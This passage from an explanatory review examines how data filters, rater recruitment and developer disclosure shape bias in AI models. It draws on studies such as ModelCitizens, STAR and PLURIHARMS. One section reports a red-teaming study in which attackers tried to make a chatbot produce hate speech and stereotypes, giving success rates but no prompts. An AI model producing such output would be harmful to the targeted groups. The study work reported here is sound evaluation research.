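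Lucy and colleagues confirmed on a much larger scale that these classifiers sort pages largely by topic. When they set a classifier based on Wikipedia to remove the lowest-scoring 10% of pages, it removed 20% of pages by people who called themselves "momma". A classifier based on Reddit links, set to keep only the highest-scoring 10%, kept 43% of pages by game developers. Pages linked to less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower.

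The filters did not always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, partly because businesses put up so many short product listings. A country's wealth did not predict its pages' scores. But people who have a website with an "about" page are already an unusual group, and the study could not include anyone who only comments on other people's sites.

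### Language models as graders

For some newer corpora, developers ask a language model to grade pages and keep the ones with high marks. FineWeb-Edu, an open corpus, was made this way by selecting educational pages from the larger FineWeb corpus. Deas and colleagues estimate that African American Language makes up about 0.03% of FineWeb and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu. The drop shows that selecting for educational pages can reduce the share of everyday language, but it doesn't prove that the grader is faulty, because pages that resemble textbooks would contain little dialect under any fair grading.

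They also ran 16 automatic filters, including tests for language, toxicity and quality, on equal numbers of AAL and white mainstream English pages. Thirteen gave the AAL pages lower scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text, which is unexpected if Wikipedia's formal style causes filters to exclude dialect.

None of these filtering studies measured disabled people's writing, but short, personal posts would probably be at a disadvantage there too.

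### How the losses add up

In an invented example, a crawler collects a million pages, of which one group wrote 20,000, or 2%. A filter keeps 30% of the group's pages and 60% of the rest, leaving 6,000 and 588,000, so the group's share falls to about 1.0%. A second filter with the same rates leaves 1,800 and 352,800, and the share falls to about 0.5%. Each filter roughly halves the group's share because it keeps the group's pages at half the rate of the others.

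*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) gives figures for the pipeline behind DCLM-Baseline, another open corpus. Three of its cleaning rules, each applied alone, left 28.2%, 45.3% and 50.4% of the original text. If the rules worked independently, all three together would have left about 6%. The whole cleaning stage left 13%, so the rules must often remove the same pages. A group that loses many pages to one rule might therefore lose fewer to the next. Lucy and colleagues tested filters one at a time, so their results don't show how much this overlap reduces the losses. After the cleaning stage, deduplication and a quality classifier reduced DCLM-Baseline to 2.1% of the original text.

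Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, found that filtering a corpus of pictures made a small group's share smaller. The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well words fit an image, to compare each picture with its alt text, the description that a web page supplies for people who use screen readers. It keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. Among about 11,000 pictures showing a single face, face-recognition software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female. After filtering, the figure was 63.9%. Hong and colleagues call it exclusion amplification when a group that starts with fewer pictures also loses a larger proportion of them. Pictures whose alt text contained words such as "lesbian" or "transgender" also passed less often than those with other identity words.

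The pattern differed for race. Under a second labelling method, pictures of Black people passed more often than pictures of white people, even though white people appeared in two-thirds of the pictures. All these labels are guesses made by software. Alt text is also nearly always written about the person in the picture rather than by them, and website owners often write it to attract search engines, so a low pass rate may partly reflect careless captions.

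### Why developers filter

Much of the web is spam, repeated boilerplate and abuse. In *What's in the Box?*, Luccioni and Viviano (2021) found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit material in Common Crawl, even after filtering. Marginalised people have their own reasons to want such text removed, since a lot of it is about them. C4's blocklist helped with this. The three AAL speakers judged a smaller share of texts stereotyped in the filtered corpus than in the unfiltered one, although they agreed so little on what counts as a stereotype that the comparison is weak.

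Filtering can also make models better. For *TBDFiltering* (2026), researchers trained versions of Google's Gemma 3 from scratch on 172 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text. The models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight common tests than models trained on a random selection. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) also reports clear gains from filtering, on Romanian translations of well-known tests. A developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose which pages to use, and choosing at random would waste much of that budget on junk.

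These gains depend on what the tests contain. Deas and colleagues note that the usual tests draw on sources such as academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to include AAL. A filter could therefore raise a model's scores while making it worse at understanding some of its users, and the developer would see only the improvement. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* also weakens the case for very strict filters, because its experiments suggest that training is "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality text.

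Filters for harmful content have a more direct trade-off. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), which reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and their data, found that these filters reduce harmful text but leave vulnerable groups less represented. In the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model classed as toxic or demeaning still passed all four filters. A filter that looked at context could in principle remove more abuse and fewer personal accounts of it.

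### Does the missing text change the model?

Most of these studies show only what filters do to a corpus. Dodge and colleagues also tested a question-answering model built on a model trained on C4. They gave it 294,000 questions that forced a choice between two ethnic groups, such as whether an Arab woman or a Jewish woman was the bad driver. The model tended to link Jewish people with good qualities and Arab people with bad ones, which matches the balance of positive words in C4. But the model had other training too, and Dodge and colleagues say plainly that they have not shown that C4 caused its answers.

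Showing a filter's effect on a group would require training two models that differ only in that filter, then testing both on something the group says or knows. *TBDFiltering* used a similar design, but with general tests. Stranisci and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Xu and colleagues in which filtering similar to a blocklist of identity terms made models perform worse for the people those terms describe. They also cite work by Longpre and colleagues showing that toxicity filters make models produce less unsafe text but somewhat weaken their other abilities. Filters therefore do change how models behave, but nobody can yet say how much harm a fall from 0.11% to 0.07% of a corpus causes.

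Filtering could affect models less than the counts suggest. C4 still contained about 280,000 pages labelled as AAL after the blocklist was applied, and a model can learn a good deal from that many. GPT-4o's notes on ableist language in the study by Smith and colleagues also suggest that plenty of knowledge survives filtering. The loss is probably worst for experiences that few people have written about, since a filter might remove nearly every account. If the only pages that named a particular harm were removed, the model could lack the concept, much as people do in hermeneutical injustice.

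### What outsiders cannot check

All this evidence comes from published corpora or filters. Deas and colleagues could not examine the text behind GPT-4o or Llama 3, so they used open corpora built to imitate commercial ones as the nearest substitute. Lucy and colleagues found that some developers described their filtering too vaguely for others to reproduce it, and some didn't describe it at all. Outsiders generally can't find out which sites supplied the text for the most widely used models, which filters the laboratory applied, in what order, or how strict they were. A laboratory might have abandoned word lists years ago, or bought books or commissioned new writing that makes up for some of what its filters removed.

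A laboratory has reasons not to publish a whole corpus, including copyright, competition and the private information in it. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that anyone who releases a filter's word list also report how often it flags text about different groups. A laboratory could report the same rates for a private filter without revealing any of the text.

Even a fully public corpus would not show who wrote it, because most pages carry no information about their authors. Dodge and colleagues consider guessing an author's identity both infeasible and ethically questionable. Lucy and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using self-descriptions that authors chose to give. They still left out race and gender, since few people state either on an "about" page. They also point out that some authors would rather no model learned from their writing.

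## Who rates and tests AI systems?

After a model's initial training, people judge its answers. Some pick the better of two replies. Others write test questions, label replies as harmful or harmless, or try to make the model misbehave. Developers recruit these people from several places, and each recruiting method leaves some people out.

### Where raters come from

Crowdworkers take small tasks from an online marketplace, usually for a set amount each. The best-known marketplace is Amazon's Mechanical Turk. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined 30 popular tests of how well models answer questions and found that half of them relied on Mechanical Turk workers.

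Other developers hire data-labelling companies, which recruit and manage the workers. These companies also supply specialists. Business Insider's *Inside the Unseen Operation to Turbocharge Claude Code* describes a project in which about 1,000 software engineers, working through the company Snorkel AI, give feedback on Anthropic's programming tool. Two of them said they earned $280 per task.

Researchers and staff often test and rate AI systems themselves. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, uses questions written by its creators. Volunteers vote on public comparison sites such as LMArena, where a visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and chooses one. The votes reflect the tastes of people who have heard of the site and enjoy comparing chatbots.

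The mix of people who do this work has changed quickly, at least in academic research. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,667 labelling and rating tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted the details of each task, and on a hand-coded sample it agreed with the final human answers about as well as two people agreed with each other. Crowdworkers did 46.7% of the tasks in 2018–2021 and 25.0% in 2022–2025. The share done by other outside groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%, and the share done by the papers' own authors rose from 6.7% to 10.5%.

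Highly expert raters did 19.2% of tasks in the earlier period and 37.2% in the later one. The coding guide's examples of expertise are medical, legal, technical and linguistic, so it is unclear how to classify a wheelchair user who judges replies about access. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, concludes that projects routinely prefer formal credentials to lived experience. It gives the example of text simplification, where academic and clinical experts often overestimate how much people with intellectual disabilities will understand. An expert's approval of a simplified text is therefore poor evidence that its intended readers can follow it.

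### How screening and pay narrow the pool

People must be able to use the platform before they can pass a screening test. Munir and colleagues report that labelling tools are often designed for desktop computers, while about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone. The tools can be adapted for these people, whom researchers tend to describe as hard to reach. Some projects have let farmers who cannot read give spoken labels.

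Many projects then keep the candidates who are accurate and fast and who agree with others. In a hypothetical example, a developer asks candidates to mark 20 chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, and requires 80% agreement with its own answers. Four of the replies praise a disabled person for doing something ordinary, and the developer has marked all four harmless. A wheelchair user marks them harmful and makes one mistake on the other replies. She matches the developer on 15 of the 20, or 75%, and fails. A candidate who considers the praise harmless and makes the same mistake scores 95% and joins the panel. The developer has excluded a disabled rater without meaning to, and the panel's members will agree closely with one another.

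Developers do need some way to check raters' work. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) questions the habit of treating all disagreement as error, but accepts that spam and inconsistent answers are common and that measuring agreement helps to catch them. As a compromise, developers could screen raters on replies with undisputed faults, such as a wrong address, and leave the compliments out of the pass mark. That would still catch someone who clicks at random. Screening seems to be becoming more common among the crowdworkers who remain. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that papers reported it for about half of crowdsourced tasks in 2018–2021 and roughly two-thirds in 2022–2025.

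Language tests can cause a similar problem. Raters need to understand English to judge English replies, but a test based on formal grammar could exclude a fluent speaker of African American Language.

Pay affects what raters say as well as who becomes a rater. If a customer can refuse to pay for answers it thinks are wrong, workers have a reason to guess what the customer wants. Munir and colleagues call this performative alignment and describe it among workers in the global South. They also cite research on women in South Asia who label data in secret, on cheap devices, because their families disapprove of the work. Payment per task also rewards speed, so a wheelchair user who stops to explain why a compliment is condescending earns nothing for the extra time.

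Volunteers do not face some of these pressures, and Munir and colleagues cite studies in which volunteers labelled specialised material more accurately than paid workers did. The review makes it plausible that fear of non-payment changes answers, but it draws on very different kinds of study, including some on ride-hailing drivers, and gives no overall estimate of how often this happens.

### What research papers record

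Papers usually report where raters came from (90.4% of tasks) and how many items they labelled (86.0%), but seldom report much about the raters as people. The table gives Kunilovskaya and colleagues' figures for the share of tasks for which papers reported each detail.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
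| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Training for the task | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Paid or unpaid | 37.5% | 63.3% |

Reporting of education rose too, from 22.2% to 47.0%. But the coding rules counted education as reported whenever a paper called its raters experts, so part of the rise comes from the shift to expert raters. The coding did not cover ethnicity or disability. The true rates across the field may be lower than those in the table, because the search favoured papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract.

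Reporting was no better overall in papers on hate speech, bias or humour, where a rater's background plausibly matters most, although these papers mentioned demographics and native language somewhat more often. The field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors about data and annotation, but it produced no clear jump in reporting.

Papers that used people to build a dataset consistently gave more detail about them than papers that used people to judge a model's output. The evaluation papers more often left out how they recruited, trained and paid their raters, even though the ratings often support the paper's main claim. Kunilovskaya and colleagues raise the possibility that some of these unnamed raters were the papers' own authors.

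The question-answering tests have the same gap. Of the 29 that used human annotators, 17 gave no demographic information, and Kraft and colleagues found none that gave age, gender or ethnicity. Half of the 30 papers did not explain how annotators were chosen. Six mentioned performance on the task, four mentioned expertise, and three mentioned availability, which could just mean that the annotators were colleagues. The specialist tests gave more detail about qualifications. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, used people with a PhD or higher. BioASQ-QA, a biomedical test, named its experts' fields and the kinds of institution where they worked.

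### Undocumented panels and skewed panels

A panel may have been varied even if the paper does not report its demographics. The researchers may not have asked, or may have asked and decided not to publish the answers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues say that a good practice may have been followed even if it was not reported.

A few papers report enough detail to show how their panels were skewed. Four of the question-answering papers mentioned a country of origin or recruitment, and it was always the United States, Canada or North America in general. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also describe a 2023 study of online attacks, in which 14 annotators labelled 15,000 comments, as a model of good reporting. The study listed the annotators' nationalities, languages, ages, genders and self-described ethnicities. Eleven were Indonesian, ten were women and none was 40 or older. Because of this list, readers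 can see that the panel had no older people and decide whether that matters for judging online abuse.

Missing records also make it hard to explain faults in a test. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions containing "he", "man" or "his" and 49 containing "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". A mostly male group of question writers could explain the gap, but nobody published the writers' genders, and women might also have written "he" by default. Kraft and colleagues wanted to test whether the people involved had caused the biases they found, but the papers disclosed too little.

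A panel can miss small groups even when its selection is unbiased. Suppose one adult in a hundred uses a wheelchair. A panel of five adults drawn at random would include no wheelchair user 95% of the time, and a panel of 40 would include none 67% of the time. To be confident of including one, a developer has to recruit wheelchair users deliberately. Even then, that person's responses may be left out of the analysis. Munir and colleagues cite research in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities by first dropping categories with few members.

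### What AI companies disclose about their raters

The rates above describe published research. Companies describe their own testing mainly in system cards, the reports they release with new models. Anthropic says in the card for Claude Opus 4.8 that it finds workers through outside platforms, according to a passage reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that compares companies' policies. The workers choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to draw harmful outputs from the model. Anthropic says it will only use platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices. The passage does not give the workers' number, countries or backgrounds. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* records that Anthropic listed data-labelling services and paid contractors among its sources of training data for the earlier Claude 4 models.

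Anthropic also lets outside organisations, including government bodies, test its models. According to *Anthropic*, an online summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, these groups looked at cyberattacks, loss of control, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. A company can therefore have serious outside testing that does not cover bias.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared many more developers. They gathered 186 reports that developers released with their models and scored each on seven topics, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. Only 15 of the reports (8%) had anything on the people who label data and moderate content. Outside researchers could not supply this information, because only the developer knows how many labellers it used and where they live.

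### Developers and outsiders on bias

Outsiders can do much more to evaluate bias, since they can test any model they can query. Reuel and colleagues collected 248 sources published after the models' release, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. Across all seven topics, outside evaluations averaged 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' own.

That comparison favors outside studies because of how Reuel and colleagues built their sample. They found outside studies by searching for each topic, so only studies that covered bias entered the sample as bias studies, while developers' reports with nothing on bias were included and scored 0. Of the 186 developer reports, 125 scored 0 for this reason. The quarterly averages imply that the other 61 scored about 2.1 on bias, which is not so far behind the outside studies. Most of the gap thus seems to come from developers who report nothing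 on bias rather than those who report badly. The scores also measure only detail, so a thorough description of a poor test could earn a 3, whether or not anyone from the affected group had a part in it.

Developers have been reporting less on bias. Their average score was about 0.9 for models released in 2022 and 2023, and about 0.6 for models released in 2024 and the first nine months of 2025. Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies, so new companies with thin reports can't be the only cause. Meta gave detailed results for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague mentions for its most recent release in the sample. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The average rose to 1.09 in the final three months of data, the highest quarterly figure since early 2023, but that quarter covers only 11 models, too few to show that the decline has ended.

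In September 2025 the team interviewed ten people who worked for companies and non-profits that develop models. One said bias received reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". The same person said developers often run evaluations only when the results help to sell a product, affect business figures or satisfy a regulator. Another thought bias depended too much on context for existing tests to capture it. Hate speech and other sensitive content got more attention, partly because companies fear for their reputations. Ten volunteers cannot show how common these views are, but their answers suggest that developers sometimes choose to stay silent about bias, and that a lack of good tests is not the only reason.

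Outside evaluators mostly study well-known American and Chinese models, so a model that is popular in one smaller country may get little scrutiny from anyone.

### Why developers seldom recruit by background

For *A hunt for the Snark*, Kapania, Taylor and Wang interviewed 16 people who build AI systems and surveyed 44. Wang (2023) reports in a summary of the study that most respondents thought annotator diversity affected dataset quality, but few considered it when recruiting. Those who did tended to consider language or location, and rarely experience. The study is small and predates ChatGPT, so practice may have changed, though Wang saw little sign of that in 2023.

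Some practitioners said that their tasks had objective answers, which for many tasks is a good reason not to consider raters' backgrounds. A wheelchair user has no special insight into whether a chatbot gave the right opening hours. Whether a supermarket has a step-free entrance is also a factual question, but someone has to think to include it in the test, and a panel hired only to check answers can't add questions.

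Many also saw disagreement between raters as bias, and tried to remove it with training and clearer instructions. A better definition helps when, for example, one rater thinks "harmful" means illegal and another thinks it means rude. But a rule that compliments are always harmless would also produce agreement, because the wheelchair user would have to ignore what she noticed.

Cost is a stronger objection. A developer that normally collects five ratings per reply would need 300, or 60 times as many, to compare ten groups of 30 raters each. Very few projects could afford that for everything they test. The cost becomes more manageable if the developer follows Bergman and colleagues and recruits more raters from a group when that group experiences the subject differently. The practitioners who did try to diversify their panels found it difficult to decide which social categories mattered.

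Developers often don't know who their raters are because another company hired them. Law and company policy may also prevent developers from asking. Wang describes practitioners who reasonably worried about collecting sensitive information and about the well-being of annotators who handle harmful content. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want far better reporting but warn against pressing researchers to collect sensitive data they do not need.

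A labelling company could keep the individual records and give the developer only totals, which would show whether a panel of 200 included any disabled people. But on a panel of 14, a published total of one wheelchair user might let colleagues identify that person.

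## Do raters from the affected group judge differently?

Recruiting raters by background costs money and reduces their privacy, so a developer will want to know how much it changes the results. In the study by Phutane and colleagues, disabled raters scored ableist comments roughly one point higher than non-disabled raters did. In studies of race, religion, gender and sexuality, in-group raters judge some content differently but don't always see more harm, and much of the disagreement between groups would probably also occur within a single group.

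### Missed harm and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared in-group and out-group raters' judgments of 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. Of these posts, 2,520 were statements from Toxigen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minorities, some hateful and some harmless. GPT-4o wrote a hostile and a friendly Reddit-style conversation around each statement, and the 4,302 versions that in-group reviewers found realistic made up the rest.

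The 828 raters all lived in the United States. Three in-group and three out-group raters scored each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to the group it was about, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts.

Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when in-group raters see harm and out-group raters do not, and amplified harm when the reverse happens. For example, if a post praises a Muslim colleague for speaking such good English, and Muslim raters find it insulting while other raters find it friendly, the out-group has missed a harm. If out-group raters object to a joke about Ramadan that Muslim raters consider harmless, they have amplified one.

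Overall, out-group raters over-reported harm more often than they missed it, especially in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jewish people. They also tended to over-report harm in posts about Black people, but they more often missed it in posts about Asian people. Over-reporting and missed harm were closer to balanced in posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

A company that adds in-group raters should therefore not assume that they will flag more posts. For several of these groups they would probably flag fewer, which could matter just as much to a group whose harmless posts moderators keep removing. To explain the difference, Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive about some groups. The wording of the task may also have contributed, because out-group raters had to guess how a post would affect other people, and someone who is unsure might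 choose a high score to be safe.

Showing raters the surrounding conversation reduced their disagreement over posts about Asian and Black people but increased it over posts about the other six groups, mainly because out-group raters missed more harm.

The researchers selected roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, so 27.5% is not an estimate for ordinary social media. Some in-group panels were also lopsided. Nine in ten of the Jewish raters were men, and more than nine in ten in-group raters for posts about women were Christian.

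### What in-group labels did for a classifier

Suvarna and colleagues then used the in-group labels to train programs that detect toxic posts. The better one, LlamaCitizen-8B, was built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It matched the in-group raters' labels on 75.2% of the 669 posts kept back for testing, up from 64.3% before this training. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best existing system they tried, scored 69.7%, and OpenAI's dedicated moderation tool scored 63.6%. A program that approved every post would already have scored about 60%, because about 60% of the posts were not toxic.

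When the same Llama model was trained on each set of labels, its accuracy rose from 64.3% to 72.3% with out-group labels, 74.9% with labels combining both groups, and 75.2% with in-group labels. Out-group labels alone therefore produced 8 of the 10.9 points gained with in-group labels, presumably because any training on this type of post helps. In-group labels improved on combined labels by 0.3 points, or two posts out of 669, and on out-group labels by a more substantial 2.9 points, or about 19 posts.

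This test favours in-group training because the in-group labels also served as the correct answers. A model trained on out-group labels would presumably have looked better if those labels had counted as correct. Even so, o4-mini agreed with in-group raters more often than LlamaCitizen did on posts about Black people (74.6% against 71.8%), and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better than LlamaCitizen on posts about Latino people.

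### Raters and attackers at Google DeepMind

An earlier controlled comparison came from red-teaming. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people tried to make a chatbot break its rules, including rules against hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes. For those two rules, the instructions named a target group by race, gender or both, such as Black women. Raters from the target group normally judged the resulting dialogues, but the researchers deliberately gave some to raters outside it.

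In-group raters judged that the chatbot broke the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, while out-group raters judged that it did in 41%. For stereotypes the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the two rules combined. In-group raters flagged 45%, but the figure for out-group raters is 30% in the text, 39% in a table and 38% in an appendix. Out-group raters flagged about 41% under each rule separately, so their combined figure should also be about 41%. The 30% is almost certainly an error, and the true gap between the groups is probably between 4 and 7 points rather than 15.

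Weidinger and colleagues also read a sample of the raters' written reasons. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, which would include the compliment about shopping. Out-group raters seemed more likely to object when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's hateful remark. They were also more willing to accept a dialogue because the chatbot had added a disclaimer. So the two groups could flag a similar share of dialogues while objecting to different ones, which may partly explain why the totals for stereotypes were so close.

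Only 17% of the dialogues went to both in-group and out-group raters, so most of the comparison is between ratings of different dialogues. Matched raters also read in their instructions that members of a group are best placed to judge harm to it because of their lived experience, which may have made them more inclined to find harm.

The researchers also tested attackers. Members of the target group carried out half of the attacks, on the theory that they would know the relevant slurs and tropes better. They made the chatbot break the intended rule in 26% of attempts, compared with 29% for out-group attackers, which was not a significant difference. However, every attacker received detailed instructions about which rule to break and which group to target. An audit in which affected people choose the targets themselves might draw more on what they know.

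### Two per cent of the variation

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that a rater's background hardly matters. In the study, 100 Americans each scored the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Most of the requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often documents in cases of self-harm.

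The team also recorded the raters' demographics and psychological traits, such as their values and empathy. Together these traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the scores, compared with about 27% for the content of the requests, so knowing a rater's traits barely improves a guess about any particular score. The traits' share rose to 6.9% when the analysis allowed the effect of one trait to depend on another. For example, politics could matter more among people who had encountered a lot of online abuse. That analysis used 24 predictors for 100 people, so some of the increase could be due to chance.

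Neither race nor sexual orientation predicted scores on its own. One of the strongest predictors was how much toxic behaviour a person had experienced online, and people who had experienced more gave higher scores. This gives some support for recruiting raters by relevant experience instead of demographic category.

Other work also finds modest demographic effects. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive comments were. Women's and men's ratings did not differ detectably. Black raters' scores averaged about 0.29 points higher than white raters', and a typical score was about 2. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) concludes that demographics influence judgments mainly in socially charged tasks, and do not consistently explain disagreement in tasks such as judging how similar two words are. It also cautions against predicting one person's ratings from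 their group.

### How a small effect and frequent disagreement can both be true

The 2% figure and the 27.5% disagreement rate measure different things, so they are compatible. Li and colleagues point out that their study's design limits how much traits can explain. A rater's traits stay the same across all 150 requests, so on their own they can explain only why some raters give higher scores on average than others. If a wheelchair user scores condescending replies higher than other raters do and crude jokes lower, her average could still be ordinary, and an analysis of averages would not show how her judgments differ.

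The requests were also not chosen to be about the raters' own groups, whereas Suvarna and colleagues compared people on posts about their own groups. Combining many subjects in one analysis can easily hide opposite effects, such as missed harm for Asian people and amplified harm for women.

Panels from different groups can often disagree about a single reply even when group membership has only a small effect on individual answers. In an invented example, 60% of in-group raters and 40% of out-group raters would flag a reply. Group membership explains only 4% of the variance in their answers, because both groups are divided. If panels of three decide by majority, an in-group panel would flag the reply 65% of the time and an out-group panel 35% of the time, so they would disagree 54% of the time. But two in-group panels would disagree with each other 46% of the time.

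With larger panels of 101 raters each, the in-group and out-group majorities would disagree about 96% of the time, while the majorities of two in-group panels would disagree only about 4% of the time. A group difference that barely helps predict one person's answer can therefore decide a large panel's verdict, while a three-person panel's verdict depends heavily on which raters happen to be on it.

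People also differ in ways that their demographics don't capture. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a person's scores for 100 requests and had it predict that person's scores for the other 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with 25 when it was given only the average scores of all raters. Raters evidently have fairly stable individual views, and knowing their race or age is a poor substitute for knowing those views.

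### How often would two panels from the same group disagree?

To interpret the 27.5% figure, we need to know how often two panels of three raters from the same group would disagree. Suppose every rater, whatever their group, has a 20% chance of flagging any post. A majority of three will then flag a post 10.4% of the time, and two majorities will differ on 2 × 0.104 × 0.896, or 19%, of posts, even though the groups don't differ. If each rater has a 40% chance, a majority will flag 35.2% of posts and two majorities will differ on 46%.

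Some posts are more contentious than others, so these figures are too crude to subtract from 27.5%. A slightly better model splits the posts into two halves. Each rater has a 10% chance of flagging a post in one half and a 70% chance in the other. Raters then flag 40% of posts overall, which matches the share of toxic posts in ModelCitizens. Their agreement beyond chance is 0.375, within the range of 0.30 to 0.47 that Suvarna and colleagues report across groups. In this model, two panels from the same group would differ on about 20% of posts.

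If that is roughly right, any two small panels would have produced most of the 27.5% disagreement. This is only an illustration, because the result depends on how contentious the posts are, and Suvarna and colleagues don't explain how they combined three scores into one label. They also don't report a same-group baseline, which could settle the question.

The direction of the disagreements is better evidence of a real group difference than their number. If both panels came from the same group, missed harm and amplified harm would be about equally common in the long run. But amplified harm clearly outnumbered missed harm for posts about women, and the reverse was true for posts about Asian people. Suvarna and colleagues also found statistically significant differences between in-group and out-group scores. So group membership probably affects ratings, but for fewer posts than the headline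 figure suggests.

### Agreement inside and outside a group

*GRASP* (2023) sets out a method that includes the missing baseline. It compares agreement within a group to agreement between its members and everyone else. Dividing in-group agreement by cross-group agreement gives the group association index. An index of 1 means that members agree with each other no more than they agree with outsiders. The calculation works with a few ratings per item, so researchers could apply it to three in-group and three out-group scores.

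In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) applied the index to DIVE, a set of 1,000 AI-generated images and their prompts. They recruited 637 raters in the United States and Britain, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity, such as Black women of Generation Z. Each image received about 32 ratings. The table shows some of the results.

| Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
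| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Black | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| White | 0.27 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| South Asian | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| East Asian | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| East Asian, aged 44 or over | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Most broad groups are close to 1. Black raters stand out, and young Black raters even more so, which shows that combining categories can reveal a shared view that a single category hides. But agreement among young Black raters is still low, at 0.33, so one of them could not represent the rest. Agreement was low in every group partly because the researchers favoured images that had divided earlier raters.

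Older East Asian raters agreed more with raters outside their group than with each other. This may be because the researchers' East Asian category consisted of people whom the recruitment platform listed as either East Asian or Middle Eastern.

Rastogi and colleagues also simulated small safety panels by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else. They counted the images that the group flagged and the others passed in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 bias-related images, the Black, Latinx and South Asian groups each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that other raters would have passed. This rule discards many one-off splits, so it gives a lower figure than 27.5%. It can't discard all of them, because each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image and every draw of five used mostly the same people.

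The other studies lack such a baseline, which makes them harder to interpret. Weidinger and colleagues report how well their raters agreed overall, but not how much more in-group raters agreed with each other than with outsiders. Li and colleagues collected enough ratings for almost any such comparison, but most of their requests had no in-group.

### Are raters reacting to harm against their own group?

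A group may score content as more harmful because its members recognise attacks on themselves, or because they score everything more severely. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, tried to separate these explanations using the DIVE ratings. Raters had scored each image from 0 to 4 for how harmful they found it and for how harmful they thought others would find it. On average, women scored harm to themselves at 0.98 and men at 0.77, while Black raters scored it at 1.09 and white raters at 0.70.

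Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves, but this gap was smaller for women than for men. Women's reactions to pictures of women do not seem to be the main reason, because the difference between women's and men's gaps fell only from 0.155 to 0.140 when Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related images. Removing 200 images that depicted race or nationality left the difference between white and non-white raters' gaps at about 0.07.

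So the differences in DIVE seem to reflect something broader than recognising harm to one's own group. But a general tendency to score severely would not explain the results in ModelCitizens, where Black raters gave posts about Black people lower scores than outsiders did. In DIVE, Black raters gave images higher scores than other groups did. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but familiarity with how people talk about one's own group is a plausible reason for the lower scores. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare each group's ratings of content about itself with its ratings of content about other groups.

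The gap between harm to oneself and harm to others may also help explain amplified harm. If people generally expect others to be hurt more than they are themselves, out-group raters will overestimate harm whenever they are asked about someone else's reaction.

The raters' 5,372 comments show that some disagreement had little to do with group membership. Some people took a badly drawn face for a sign of pain, while others saw only a technical fault. In 168 comments, raters said they were confused by what they saw. Weidinger and colleagues also found that some raters disagreed because the rules did not specify whether a fictional story could count as promoting a stereotype.

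### Should the in-group's label count as the truth?

Suvarna and colleagues want in-group labels to be the gold standard for detecting toxic content. The case for this is strongest when the question is about the group's own reaction. If a developer wants to know whether wheelchair users find a compliment condescending, wheelchair users' answers are direct evidence, while everyone else's are predictions. Weidinger and colleagues add that, as a matter of legitimacy, the people targeted by hateful content should arguably have priority in judging it.

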